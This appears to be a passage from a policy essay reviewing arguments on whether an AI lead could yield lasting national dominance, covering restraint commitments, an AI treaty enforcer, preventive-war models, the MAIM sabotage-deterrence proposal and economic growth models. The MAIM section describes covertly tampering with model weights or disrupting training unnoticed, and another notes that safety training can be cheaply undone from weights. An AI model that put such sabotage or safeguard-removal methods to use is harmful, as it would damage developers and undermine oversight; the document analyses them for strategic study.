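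The leader's promise of restraint may not have to last forever. A follower that expects to catch up in five years needs to trust that promise only until then. After that, the leader has to worry about whether the follower will keep its own promises. Patell and Guest leave restraint by other countries to later research.

Recent American politics has made the problem of changing intentions more serious. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, described the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the order that the United States had built after 1945. He told Maben in 2026 that the order had become more likely to collapse. Other governments now know that a president like Trump can return, he said, and polarised societies have more trouble making international commitments. A president needs an act of Congress to leave NATO formally, for example, but can badly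 weaken it without one. Ikenberry thinks Congress would have to limit what presidents can do by executive order before other countries could trust the United States again.

His theory therefore gives a follower reasons both to trust and to doubt a democracy's promises. Legislatures can make a promise harder to break, but an election can bring in a president who opposed it. The theory gives even less reason to trust a promise from Beijing, because foreign governments see little of how the Communist Party makes decisions and have little chance to influence them.

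### Ways to make restraint more believable

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be. Diplomacy would be the easiest to start. American officials could regularly discuss their plans for AI with Chinese officials and emphasise uses that benefit both countries, such as curing diseases. If American aims had not changed, regular contact would also give China fresh evidence of that. But private assurances are easy to give, and the United States might not discover until too late that China did not believe them.

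The United States could also build limits into its AI systems. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave, and train the system to refuse to help with attacks. Special hardware might prevent AI from having certain dangerous abilities, but it could take several years to develop. If such limits worked perfectly, the United States could not use its AI to overpower another country, even if its leaders wanted to.

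Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse to help with attacks, and anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can cheaply undo some of its safety training. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems without these limits. Even an AI that would never help with an attack might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that would help with one.

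Changes to American institutions could make a promise to China harder for the United States to break. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, tell more members of Congress about its most secret weapons programmes, and give Congress more say over any first strike. These reforms would need to cover AI attacks, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, a bill that Congress never passed, would not have counted such an attack as a significant conflict, because it defined one as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. Reforms aimed at AI weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that the United States expected to have them soon. And American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to benefit.

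*Law-Following AI 3* raises a further difficulty for legal limits, arguing that an AI built to do what its operators want will, by default, have incentives to break the law. If so, two countries that agreed not to race and to share the economic gains from AGI could not be confident that each other's AI would later respect the agreement.

A more radical approach would be for the United States to hand over something valuable that it would lose by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest that it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. An aggressive US government might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike the host at the same time as its main target. The larger problem is that chips worth a great deal today might be worth little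 to a country that AI had made enormously rich, and a stake large enough to deter it might be politically impossible to hand over.

Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and automatic shutdowns of American military data centres after a first strike. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today. They concede that their proposals would probably not fully reassure a rival convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it.

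### Leaving the follower able to protect itself

A settlement would need less trust if the follower could defend itself against a leader that broke its word. This idea is central to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for the research organisation RAND. Mazarr was responding to a proposal for powerful states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate other countries.

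Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He therefore proposes that the United States keep up in AI, gather better intelligence on other countries' programmes and, above all, make itself harder to cripple. It could spread out and conceal its data centres, protect its power and water systems from cyberattack, and preserve its ability to retaliate. He takes this lesson from the Cold War, when neither superpower could expect to strike first and escape retaliation.

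This plan depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country ever gets a sudden chance to dominate. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, the follower might not have time to protect itself. The plan also suits a leader seeking peace more than one seeking hegemony, because a rival that can withstand American pressure can also refuse American rules.

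Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how governments could use tamper-resistant devices on AI chips to check or enforce agreements. They distinguish two kinds of promise that a country leading in AI might make. A sovereignty guarantee would let it pull far ahead but bar it from threatening other countries' independence, for instance by developing defences that made their nuclear weapons useless. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop it from getting too far ahead.

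Countries could guarantee a balance of power in several ways. They could limit the size of their AI models or the total compute in their data centres. The leader could give others access to its best models, on terms it could not later withdraw. Each side could hold a veto over the other's chips or largest training runs, which would let the follower bargain for access or a slowdown. Countries could also put all frontier research into a joint project, or agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size.

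None of these would freeze the balance completely. Under a cap on model size, for example, researchers would still find ways to get more from the same resources, and a country with more chips overall could use them to speed up that work.

Aarne and Petrie expect the leader to prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because the leader could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. The follower has reason to insist on a balance of power while it still has military and economic leverage. If the follower accepted a ban on particular weapons, the leader might race ahead and invent others that the ban did not cover, and by then the follower would be too weak to renegotiate. Under a sovereignty guarantee, inspectors might have to monitor the leader's entire research system to rule this out.

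A leader could guarantee other states' sovereignty and remain a hegemon, since it could still set most of the rules. Guaranteeing a balance of power would mean largely giving up hegemony, so a leader's willingness to do so is a better guide to how much it values a settlement.

### A joint enforcer

Under a more ambitious proposal, the two governments would not need to trust each other. The online essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, suggests that rivals could build an AI to enforce their agreement and give it control of their weapons. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger that a declining power will start a preventive war against a rising one.

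Citizens can make deals with strangers because the state will punish anyone who breaks a contract. Countries have no such authority above them. An AI could enforce agreements between countries if it followed the agreed rules indefinitely and neither side could change those rules alone.

In the earlier example of two states dividing 1,000 points, peace failed because the follower would have demanded more after catching up. If an enforcer controlled both armies, the follower could not use its new strength to reopen the deal. This would remove the leader's reason to attack early and give the follower a reason to trust the leader to keep its side of the bargain.

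*Freeing Thucydides* sets two conditions. The AIs must be able to construct such a deal, and the people in charge must trust them.

The AIs might fail to work out a deal if a government had already locked its systems into refusing to bargain. Opposed goals alone would not be a serious obstacle. Two states that both wanted to control the same territory could hold a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. Bargaining would fail if each side valued the other's suffering for its own sake, since the destruction would then be part of its goal, but the essay treats this as far-fetched.

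Verification is a more realistic obstacle. People cannot tell how an AI will behave just by inspecting its weights. One side might secretly sabotage a jointly trained system, and any tool for detecting sabotage would need checking too. The essay argues that the two sides need only enough confidence to make the deal better than the alternative. Very capable AIs might provide it by inspecting each other, training the enforcer together or keeping its weights in joint custody. This is plausible, but engineers still struggle to make today's AI systems reliably refuse dangerous requests, which suggests they would have much to learn before anyone could safely give an AI control of two nuclear arsenals.

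Leaders might also refuse to trust the AIs. *Freeing Thucydides* expects this to become less of a problem as armies and economies come to depend on AI, because the systems explaining the deal would be ones that leaders already relied on for critical work. But a president might trust an AI to run a supply network and still refuse to let it decide when the country could defend itself. One state might also gain a decisive advantage during the negotiations, before leaders came to trust the AIs.

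The essay cites the American states, which gave military power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union, which gave up some of their sovereignty. These examples show that governments sometimes accept a higher authority, but eleven American states later tried to leave and the federal government fought a civil war to stop them. The European Union has no army to hold its members, and Britain left in 2020. A settlement enforced by an AI that controlled all major weapons would be much harder to leave, which would make it more durable but would also make any mistake in its rules harder to correct.

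In a comment on the essay, one reader objects that rising stakes could make the uncertainty unbearable and lead to war before anyone reached a deal. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that faster change makes promises harder to trust, but predicts that the higher stakes will also push governments to negotiate. Which effect would be stronger depends on whether AI helps governments make agreements before it gives them the means to win a war.

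If the plan worked, it would create a singleton, although neither the leading country nor its rival would rule through it. The terms would reflect the balance of power when the two sides signed. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders personally rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world's wealth among themselves and use the enforcer to make the division permanent.

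## The view that rivals would resist dominance and outlast it

If a follower refused every settlement, or the leader never offered one, the leader would have to hold its position against states that wanted to end its dominance. Sceptics of lasting dominance expect this to become harder with time, as other countries grow stronger and staying ahead takes more resources. They add that a leader who tries to avoid this decline by making its position permanent while it can gives its rivals a reason to attack first.

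The claim that dominance fades draws on a long debate about American power since the Soviet collapse. The claim that rivals would attack early rests more on theory, because no state has come close to the advantage that AI might bring.

### Waiting for a counterweight

States balance against a powerful country when they build up their own forces or form alliances to restrain it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that any great concentration of power eventually provokes this response, because weaker states cannot count on the strongest one to treat them well. Christopher Layne applied the idea to the United States in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) and forecast that new great powers would end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010.

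American officials hoped to prevent this. A draft Pentagon planning document, leaked in March 1992, proposed paying enough attention to the interests of advanced industrial countries to keep them from challenging American leadership. It also called for ways to deter potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger role. The Pentagon dropped this language from later drafts, but Layne thought it reflected official policy.

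Layne admitted in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that the forecast had failed, and he gave three reasons. Other major powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. The most likely challengers (Russia, China, Germany and Japan) all had internal problems that held them back. He and Waltz had also not understood that an established hegemon is harder to balance against than a rising one.

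Layne still thought the underlying argument was right, and that China's rise might slowly be confirming it. He believed that China was closing the economic and technological gap before attempting an arms build-up that might provoke the United States. He saw Beijing's talk of a "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that it feared preventive American action. A country behind in AI could similarly build power stations, chip factories and research centres for commercial reasons, and postpone military uses until the programme was too large to stop.

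China is now the only close competitor to the United States in AI, which fits Layne's argument much better than it fits the dates he predicted. He concedes that balance-of-power theory cannot predict how long a counterweight will take to form. A government that hoped to dominate for thirty years could therefore accept the theory and still think dominance worth pursuing.

### The rising cost of staying on top

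Robert Gilpin argued that a dominant state can decline even if its rivals don't form an alliance against it. In *Equilibrium and Decline*, a chapter of his 1981 book *War and Change in World Politics*, he wrote that such a state eventually reaches a point where further expansion is no longer profitable. After that, the cost of defending its position tends to rise faster than its ability to pay. This happens partly because other countries adopt the technology and methods that made the dominant state strong, so it has to spend more to keep the same lead over them.

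If the cost of defending a hegemon's position grows even slightly faster than its income, the difference matters over a few decades. Suppose a hegemon starts by spending 4% of its income on defending its position. If its income grows by 2% a year and the cost of defence by 4%, that share doubles to 8% in about 36 years.

The American record only partly supports Gilpin. In 2009, eighteen years after the Soviet collapse and while fighting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States spent a smaller share of GDP on its military than during most of the Cold War, so it could easily afford its position. But the same money bought a smaller advantage over China each decade, as Gilpin would have expected.

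AI could help a leader escape this trap if it made the leader's economy grow faster than its military costs, but it would worsen the trap if followers could cheaply copy each advance the leader had paid to discover.

### A lead too large to challenge

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American dominance was durable and peaceful. He thought that once the strongest state's lead passes a threshold, other states would lose too much by balancing against it. A country that moved first would attract the hostility of the United States long before any coalition was strong enough to protect it, so most countries would do better to cooperate. There would be no contest for first place, and the United States could calm regional disputes that might otherwise cause arms races. Wohlforth saw American withdrawal from world affairs as the main threat to this order.

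He was right that no great-power coalition would form against the United States in the years that followed, although Waltz and Layne expected one. He also predicted that no state would be able to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades, but China's economy overtook the American one in the mid-2010s, after adjusting for differences in prices.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) accept that the American lead has shrunk but maintain that the world is still unipolar, because other countries cannot match American power by forming alliances or building up their armed forces. Their critics reply in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023) that the existence of such balancing matters more than its intensity, and that Washington already behaves like a government under pressure from a rival. They also doubt that the American lead in technology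 would decide a war with China, since China now makes a great deal of good equipment, even if little of it is the best.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "pole". In a version of the reply published by the Cato Institute, the critics note that scholars count Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its time. For a government that wants to set the world's rules, whether a rival is a pole matters less than whether it can refuse to follow those rules, which a country can often do with much less than equal power.

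Wohlforth's threshold may also be harder to reach in AI. The American lead of the 1990s consisted largely of ships, aircraft, bases and alliances that had taken decades to build. An AI lead of a few months would deter balancing only if the leader turned it into an advantage that rivals would need much longer to match.

### Lasting without being peaceful

Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), asked whether unipolarity was peaceful, leaving aside how long it would last. Between 1989 and 2011 the United States fought four wars against other states: over Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. It was at war for 13 of those 22 years. This period made up less than 10% of the country's history but more than 25% of its time at war.

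Monteiro explained these wars by the choices open to the strongest state. It can defend the existing distribution of territory, alliances and power, or try to change it in its own favour. Either policy brings it into conflict with states that object, especially those that are too weak to deter it and have no other great power to protect them. If it withdraws instead, other states are more likely to fight each other. Countries with nuclear weapons are much safer because they can deter even the strongest state.

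He did not try to show that unipolar worlds are more violent than others, and he thought the period too short to test this properly. Al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001, which led to the war in Afghanistan, are also hard to explain by the distribution of power between states. His figures do show that a state with no equal can still spend much of its time fighting.

In his later book, Monteiro argued that the United States could preserve its military lead if it was willing to fight frequent wars and accommodate China's economic growth. China would then have little reason to start an expensive military competition. AI makes this bargain harder to keep, because the data centres that help an economy grow can also help design weapons. A dominant state that tried to hold back a rival's AI would also threaten the rival's growth.

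Powerful states often fight weaker opponents without winning. Mateusz, writing on LessWrong about work done at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far stronger than its opponents. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact.

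These cases reflect limits on what a strong state is willing to do as much as limits on what it can do. Any modern army could conquer North Sentinel in a day, but Mateusz argues that the harm would be morally unacceptable. AI might reduce that harm by letting a state disarm an enemy without killing many people. If it did not, a country could win the AI race and gain a better bargaining position and a frightened rival, but still be unable to dictate terms.

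Other countries tolerated American power after 1991 partly because few of them feared conquest. They would have much more to fear from a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage, so the weak balancing of the 1990s is a poor guide to how they would respond.

### Why a state might attack before it declines

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell modeled when a shift in power leaves no deal that both sides would prefer to war. In a simple version, two states divide 100 points in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period takes everything in both. The declining state's chance of winning a war falls from p in the first period to p − d in the second. It loses c points by fighting in either period.

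If the declining state fights now, it can expect 200p − c. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 points in the first period. In the second, the rising state has to offer it only what it could expect from fighting then, 100(p − d) − c. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 100(p − d) − c. The cost of war is the same in both totals and cancels out, so war is the better choice for the declining state whenever p + d is greater than 1.

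Suppose an AI leader has a 90% chance of winning a war now but expects the follower to make a breakthrough that cuts this to 30%. Here p is 0.9 and d is 0.6, which add up to 1.5. If war takes 20 points off the leader's payoff, fighting now is worth 160 (180 less 20), while fighting later would be worth 10 (30 less 20). Even if the follower handed over everything in the first period, the leader could expect at most 110 from peace, so it would still prefer to attack. The follower would promise a larger share later, but nothing would make it keep that promise.

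If the leader's chances were going to fall by only 5 percentage points, p + d would be 0.95. A later war would be worth 65 points to the leader (85 less 20), and peace could be worth up to 165. The follower could prevent a war by giving up at least 95 of the first 100 points. The danger therefore depends on how far power will shift before the two sides can bargain again, so a sudden breakthrough in AI is more dangerous than steady progress.

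A very destructive war changes the result, because the worst the rising state can offer is nothing. In the example with the large shift, a leader that would lose more than 80 points by fighting is better off taking 100 points now and nothing later. A nuclear war could easily be that destructive, so the danger of preventive war depends heavily on whether the leader could use AI to protect itself from retaliation.

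The follower can also be the side that fears decline, if it expects the leader to pull away. When the two periods are equally valuable, a state with less than an even chance of winning never meets the condition for war, since its chances cannot fall below zero. But AI dominance might last far longer than the race for it. Suppose the first period is worth 100 points and the second 900, and the follower's chance of winning will fall from 40% to 5%. If it would again lose 20 points by fighting, war now is worth 380 points to it (40% of 1,000, less 20). Peace now is worth at most 125, which is all 100 points from the first period plus the 25 it could expect from a later war (5% of 900, less 20). The follower would attack even though it would probably lose. In practice, "winning" might mean only wrecking the leader's AI programme.

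Both governments might fear decline at the same time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The leader could believe that the follower was about to catch up while the follower believed that the leader was about to pull far ahead. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because a country might enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy was already in its networks.

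### Deterring a monopoly by threatening sabotage

If a large shift in power makes war likely, rivals might keep the peace by preventing the shift. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that Mazarr criticised. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur.

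They argue that a country would feel threatened by a rival's attempt to build superintelligence because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A government that expected either outcome would try to disable the project before it was complete. Knowing this, other governments would hesitate to start one.

A rival could begin with spying and then move to covert sabotage. It might bribe or blackmail employees to tamper with a model's weights, or have hackers quietly disrupt training so that the finished system performed poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. AI training is unpredictable even without interference, so the developers might not notice the sabotage. If these methods failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or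 power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not protect itself well enough. No country can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and employees could still sabotage it. They therefore believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

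They also think governments would need to maintain it by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to spread out and hide its data centres so that nobody can cripple them. If two rival powers both did this, neither could rely on sabotage to stop the other from gaining a decisive lead.

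MAIM also works differently from the nuclear deterrence that inspired its name. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can usually tell when one has happened. Under MAIM, a government has to act before the danger arrives, based on a judgement about what its rival's computers will soon be able to do. Sabotage would harm the government that carries it out much less than war would, which makes the threat more believable but also makes it more tempting to act on a mistaken judgement.

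If the threat worked, no state could gain the power to dominate the rest, but a leader could still be richer and better armed than its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue others without making their nuclear weapons useless. They write that superpowers would refuse to accept any large disadvantage in AI. But a government might hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country to prevent subnuclear dominance, and a patient leader could build an ordinary hegemony without giving its rivals a clear reason to strike.

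### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by accepting the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this and care most about their own survival. China or Russia would then have as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to finish it.

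They consider three ways the United States might avoid war. Its rivals might be unaware of what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race them. It might keep its progress secret, but rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains, construction and researchers. Or a rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that the United States would have no spare time to make its AI safe.

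If spies can steal the leader's research, the follower can keep pace. Better security could prevent this, but the follower may then turn to force. Concentrating the project in a few secure sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players in such games know they are not risking real cities, so this is weak evidence of what a government would do.

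A state that escaped attack would still face two dangers. An AI system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race to build it would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a country does better on average by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

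The result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 points instead of 2, a country would do better to hold back only if its rival was more likely than not to hold back too. If the lone racer got more than 10, each side would do better to race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who favour racing believe something close to this, because they think the winner would probably stay in control and its rivals would probably not attack.

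*The Manhattan Trap* also gives an example of how fear of a rival can outweigh caution. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it.

The argument is most effective against a government that races only out of fear. If no one else were trying to build superintelligence, such a government would have no reason to start. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might see an unaware rival as an opportunity. Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance goes beyond what a purely defensive government would need.

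### Would a rival really attack?

Rendall and colleagues are less certain that a race would lead to preventive war, and they find reasons both to expect war and to doubt it. They also warn that a country in a race might lose it or lose control of its own AI.

Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. A cyberattack might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity its government could call harmless. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war on those grounds.

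Yet the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States and China could also come into conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, before either had superintelligence. Fearon doubts that AI could defeat every measure a country might take to protect its nuclear weapons, but leaders who feared that it could might still fire them early in a crisis.

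Rendall and colleagues also dispute the assumption that a race for superintelligence is already under way. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced it was in such a race would be unlikely to do this. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

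They also direct this argument at Aschenbrenner, whose plan was to win first and then offer China a settlement. He seemed to assume that China would not attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence.

### Missing or misreading the moment

A rival can stop a bid for dominance only if it notices in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why it might not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and be harder to detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come too quickly for governments to respond, or be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself provoke a crisis, since a government that steals information to judge a rival's progress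 could also use it to catch up.

A government could misjudge a rival's AI progress in two ways. It might overlook a new type of model and learn of it only after the rival had become dominant. Or it might see the rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. If each side expected the other to strike on weak evidence, both would feel pressure to strike first.

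Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real breakthroughs were rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of nearing a decisive breakthrough in any year. Its enemy's spies detect 90% of these cases but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, they would report 45 of the 50 real cases and raise 95 false alarms, so about two thirds of their warnings would be wrong.

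Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They argue that governments should supplement spying with inspections, which the threat of sabotage gives each side the leverage to demand. Governments could allow visits to data centres, as they once allowed unarmed flights over each other's territory under the Open Skies Treaty. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, without revealing commercial or military secrets. AI Frontiers replies that such tools do not yet exist and might arrive after AI has crossed the dangerous thresholds.

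*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, and they note that past inspection regimes succeeded under these conditions. A secret government project would meet these conditions, but they hold much less today, when private companies develop the most advanced models and sell access to them.

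A government could also act without clear evidence. Under MAIM, any rival that considers a project unacceptably dangerous may disable it long before it is complete. In the example above, suppose the spies lowered their standard of proof until they caught 99% of breakthroughs but raised false alarms in 30% of the other years. About 85% of their warnings would then be wrong. A government that acted on every warning would mostly sabotage harmless projects, and its rival would have good reason to hit back.

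How well sabotage could prevent dominance depends on how a breakthrough happens. If it required months of training in a few enormous data centres, rivals would have time to investigate, complain and demand an inspection before they used force. If a laboratory could achieve it in weeks with a new algorithm and the computers it already had, the leader might become dominant before anyone else knew. Rivals that expected that kind of breakthrough would have to choose between attacking on suspicion and trusting the leader's restraint.

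## Economic models of whether a lead grows or shrinks

A government might also become dominant without attacking anyone. If AI made its economy grow faster than every other economy for long enough, it could outproduce the rest of the world combined. Whether this could happen depends on whether the leader widens its lead by reinvesting its gains faster than followers narrow it by copying the leader's technology.

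Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines how far ahead reinvestment could put a country. It begins with a model without copying, then considers what copying would change. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, 2026) models reinvestment and copying in one set of equations.

### Why a larger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, so one that starts eight times as large as the other will still be eight times as large a century later.

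Davidson thinks AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into workers. Today a country can use its income to build more factories, but not to produce more workers to run them. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it could build both the factories and the workforce, and each round of investment would enlarge the economy that pays for the next. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

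He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is elapsed time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size affects growth. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the follower with 40, time is in years, and k is 0.001. The leader's economy initially grows at 6% a year and the follower's at 4%. After 15 years, the leader produces 600 and the follower 100, so the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%. After 16.6 years, the leader produces 15,000 and the follower about 119, so the leader's share is above 99%. Soon afterwards, the leader's output in the equation becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until some physical or technological limit slows it.

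The follower in this example stays about eight years and four months behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars, while the gap in output grows. The argument therefore depends on how fast growth eventually gets. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If it kept that 14-year lead until output doubled every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead and have 128 times its rival's output.

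Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate how quickly physical production could grow. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots that can build more robots would come next, followed by machines that build at the atomic scale. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would first double in about a year, given plenty of AI to design and manage the work.

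Later doublings would be faster because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three would take three years in total, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so the stock of robots would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, and note that fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days.

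Davidson and Hadshar call this a rough research note. They had no reliable cost data for robots and relied mainly on data from other industries, such as chemicals and energy. They also guess that raw material shortages will not hold back growth, but call this an important subject for further research.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's equation treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy, which puts a leader that tries to grow without trading partners at a disadvantage. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so suppose it starts at 25 and the rest of the world at 75. With the same value of k, the United States would reach about 36 after 12 years and the rest of the world 750. The American share would fall from 25% to less than 5%.

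Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks AI might take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70%. The same gain would take China from a fifth to two thirds.

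Britain's rise is weak evidence about whether a country that already produces a quarter of world output could reach 70%, because it took four centuries and still left more than 90% of output to other countries. Davidson's other route looks more practical because, by his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output. But the dominant power would then be a coalition, and the American government would need the others to stay in it.

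A bloc that stopped trading with everyone else would also have to make everything it used to import. Chips are the hardest case because several countries each perform steps that no one else can easily take over. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines chipmakers need, and Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover ASML's methods before it could produce more chips.

Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60% of world output would still have 60% afterwards, and could still outgrow the rest. He thinks a government might accept the loss because fast growth would soon make up for it. The leader could also use the threat of a break to negotiate a better trade deal, or reduce its dependence on others gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible.

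The argument depends on who loses more. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 and the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 27, the leader would drop to 43% of the total and the others would outgrow it.

In Davidson's equation, a country recovers from a break much faster if it waits until its output is larger. If output falls from 60 to 20, the growth rate also falls, from 6% to 2%, and the country needs 33 years to get back to 60. If it waits until output is 600 and then takes the same proportional loss, it recovers in just over three years. But waiting also gives followers more time to learn from the leader's products.

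### Copying the leader

Davidson considers this learning the most convincing objection to his argument. A follower can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that already existed.

A leader trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop others from copying much of its technology. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that could improve its answers by using more computing power to produce them. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign developers can also train their models on the outputs of any model they can pay to use, and engineers can take apart any chip, phone or robot they can buy.

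The leader's own companies would be an obstacle too. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, because AI that can design a factory is most valuable where there are workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. For example, an American system might show workers in an existing German factory how to make robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. American companies might take much of the profit, but Germany would have the factories and could tax them.

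The American government could forbid such sales. A ban would make the country poorer in the short run, and Chinese companies might take the business instead. Davidson thinks it would also offend Americans who value free trade and do not want to impoverish other democracies. He sees two ways a ban might happen anyway. The United States and its allies could extend today's restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power in the United States could use obedient AI systems to control the economy and block trade.

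A single company might find it easier to keep its technology to itself. Davidson considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that one company could outgrow the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and an extremely fast way to turn that into factories and machines. If it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, for example, that capital would have to double every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. A government that hoped to dominate the world through its leading AI company would have to make sure the company did not outgrow the government first.

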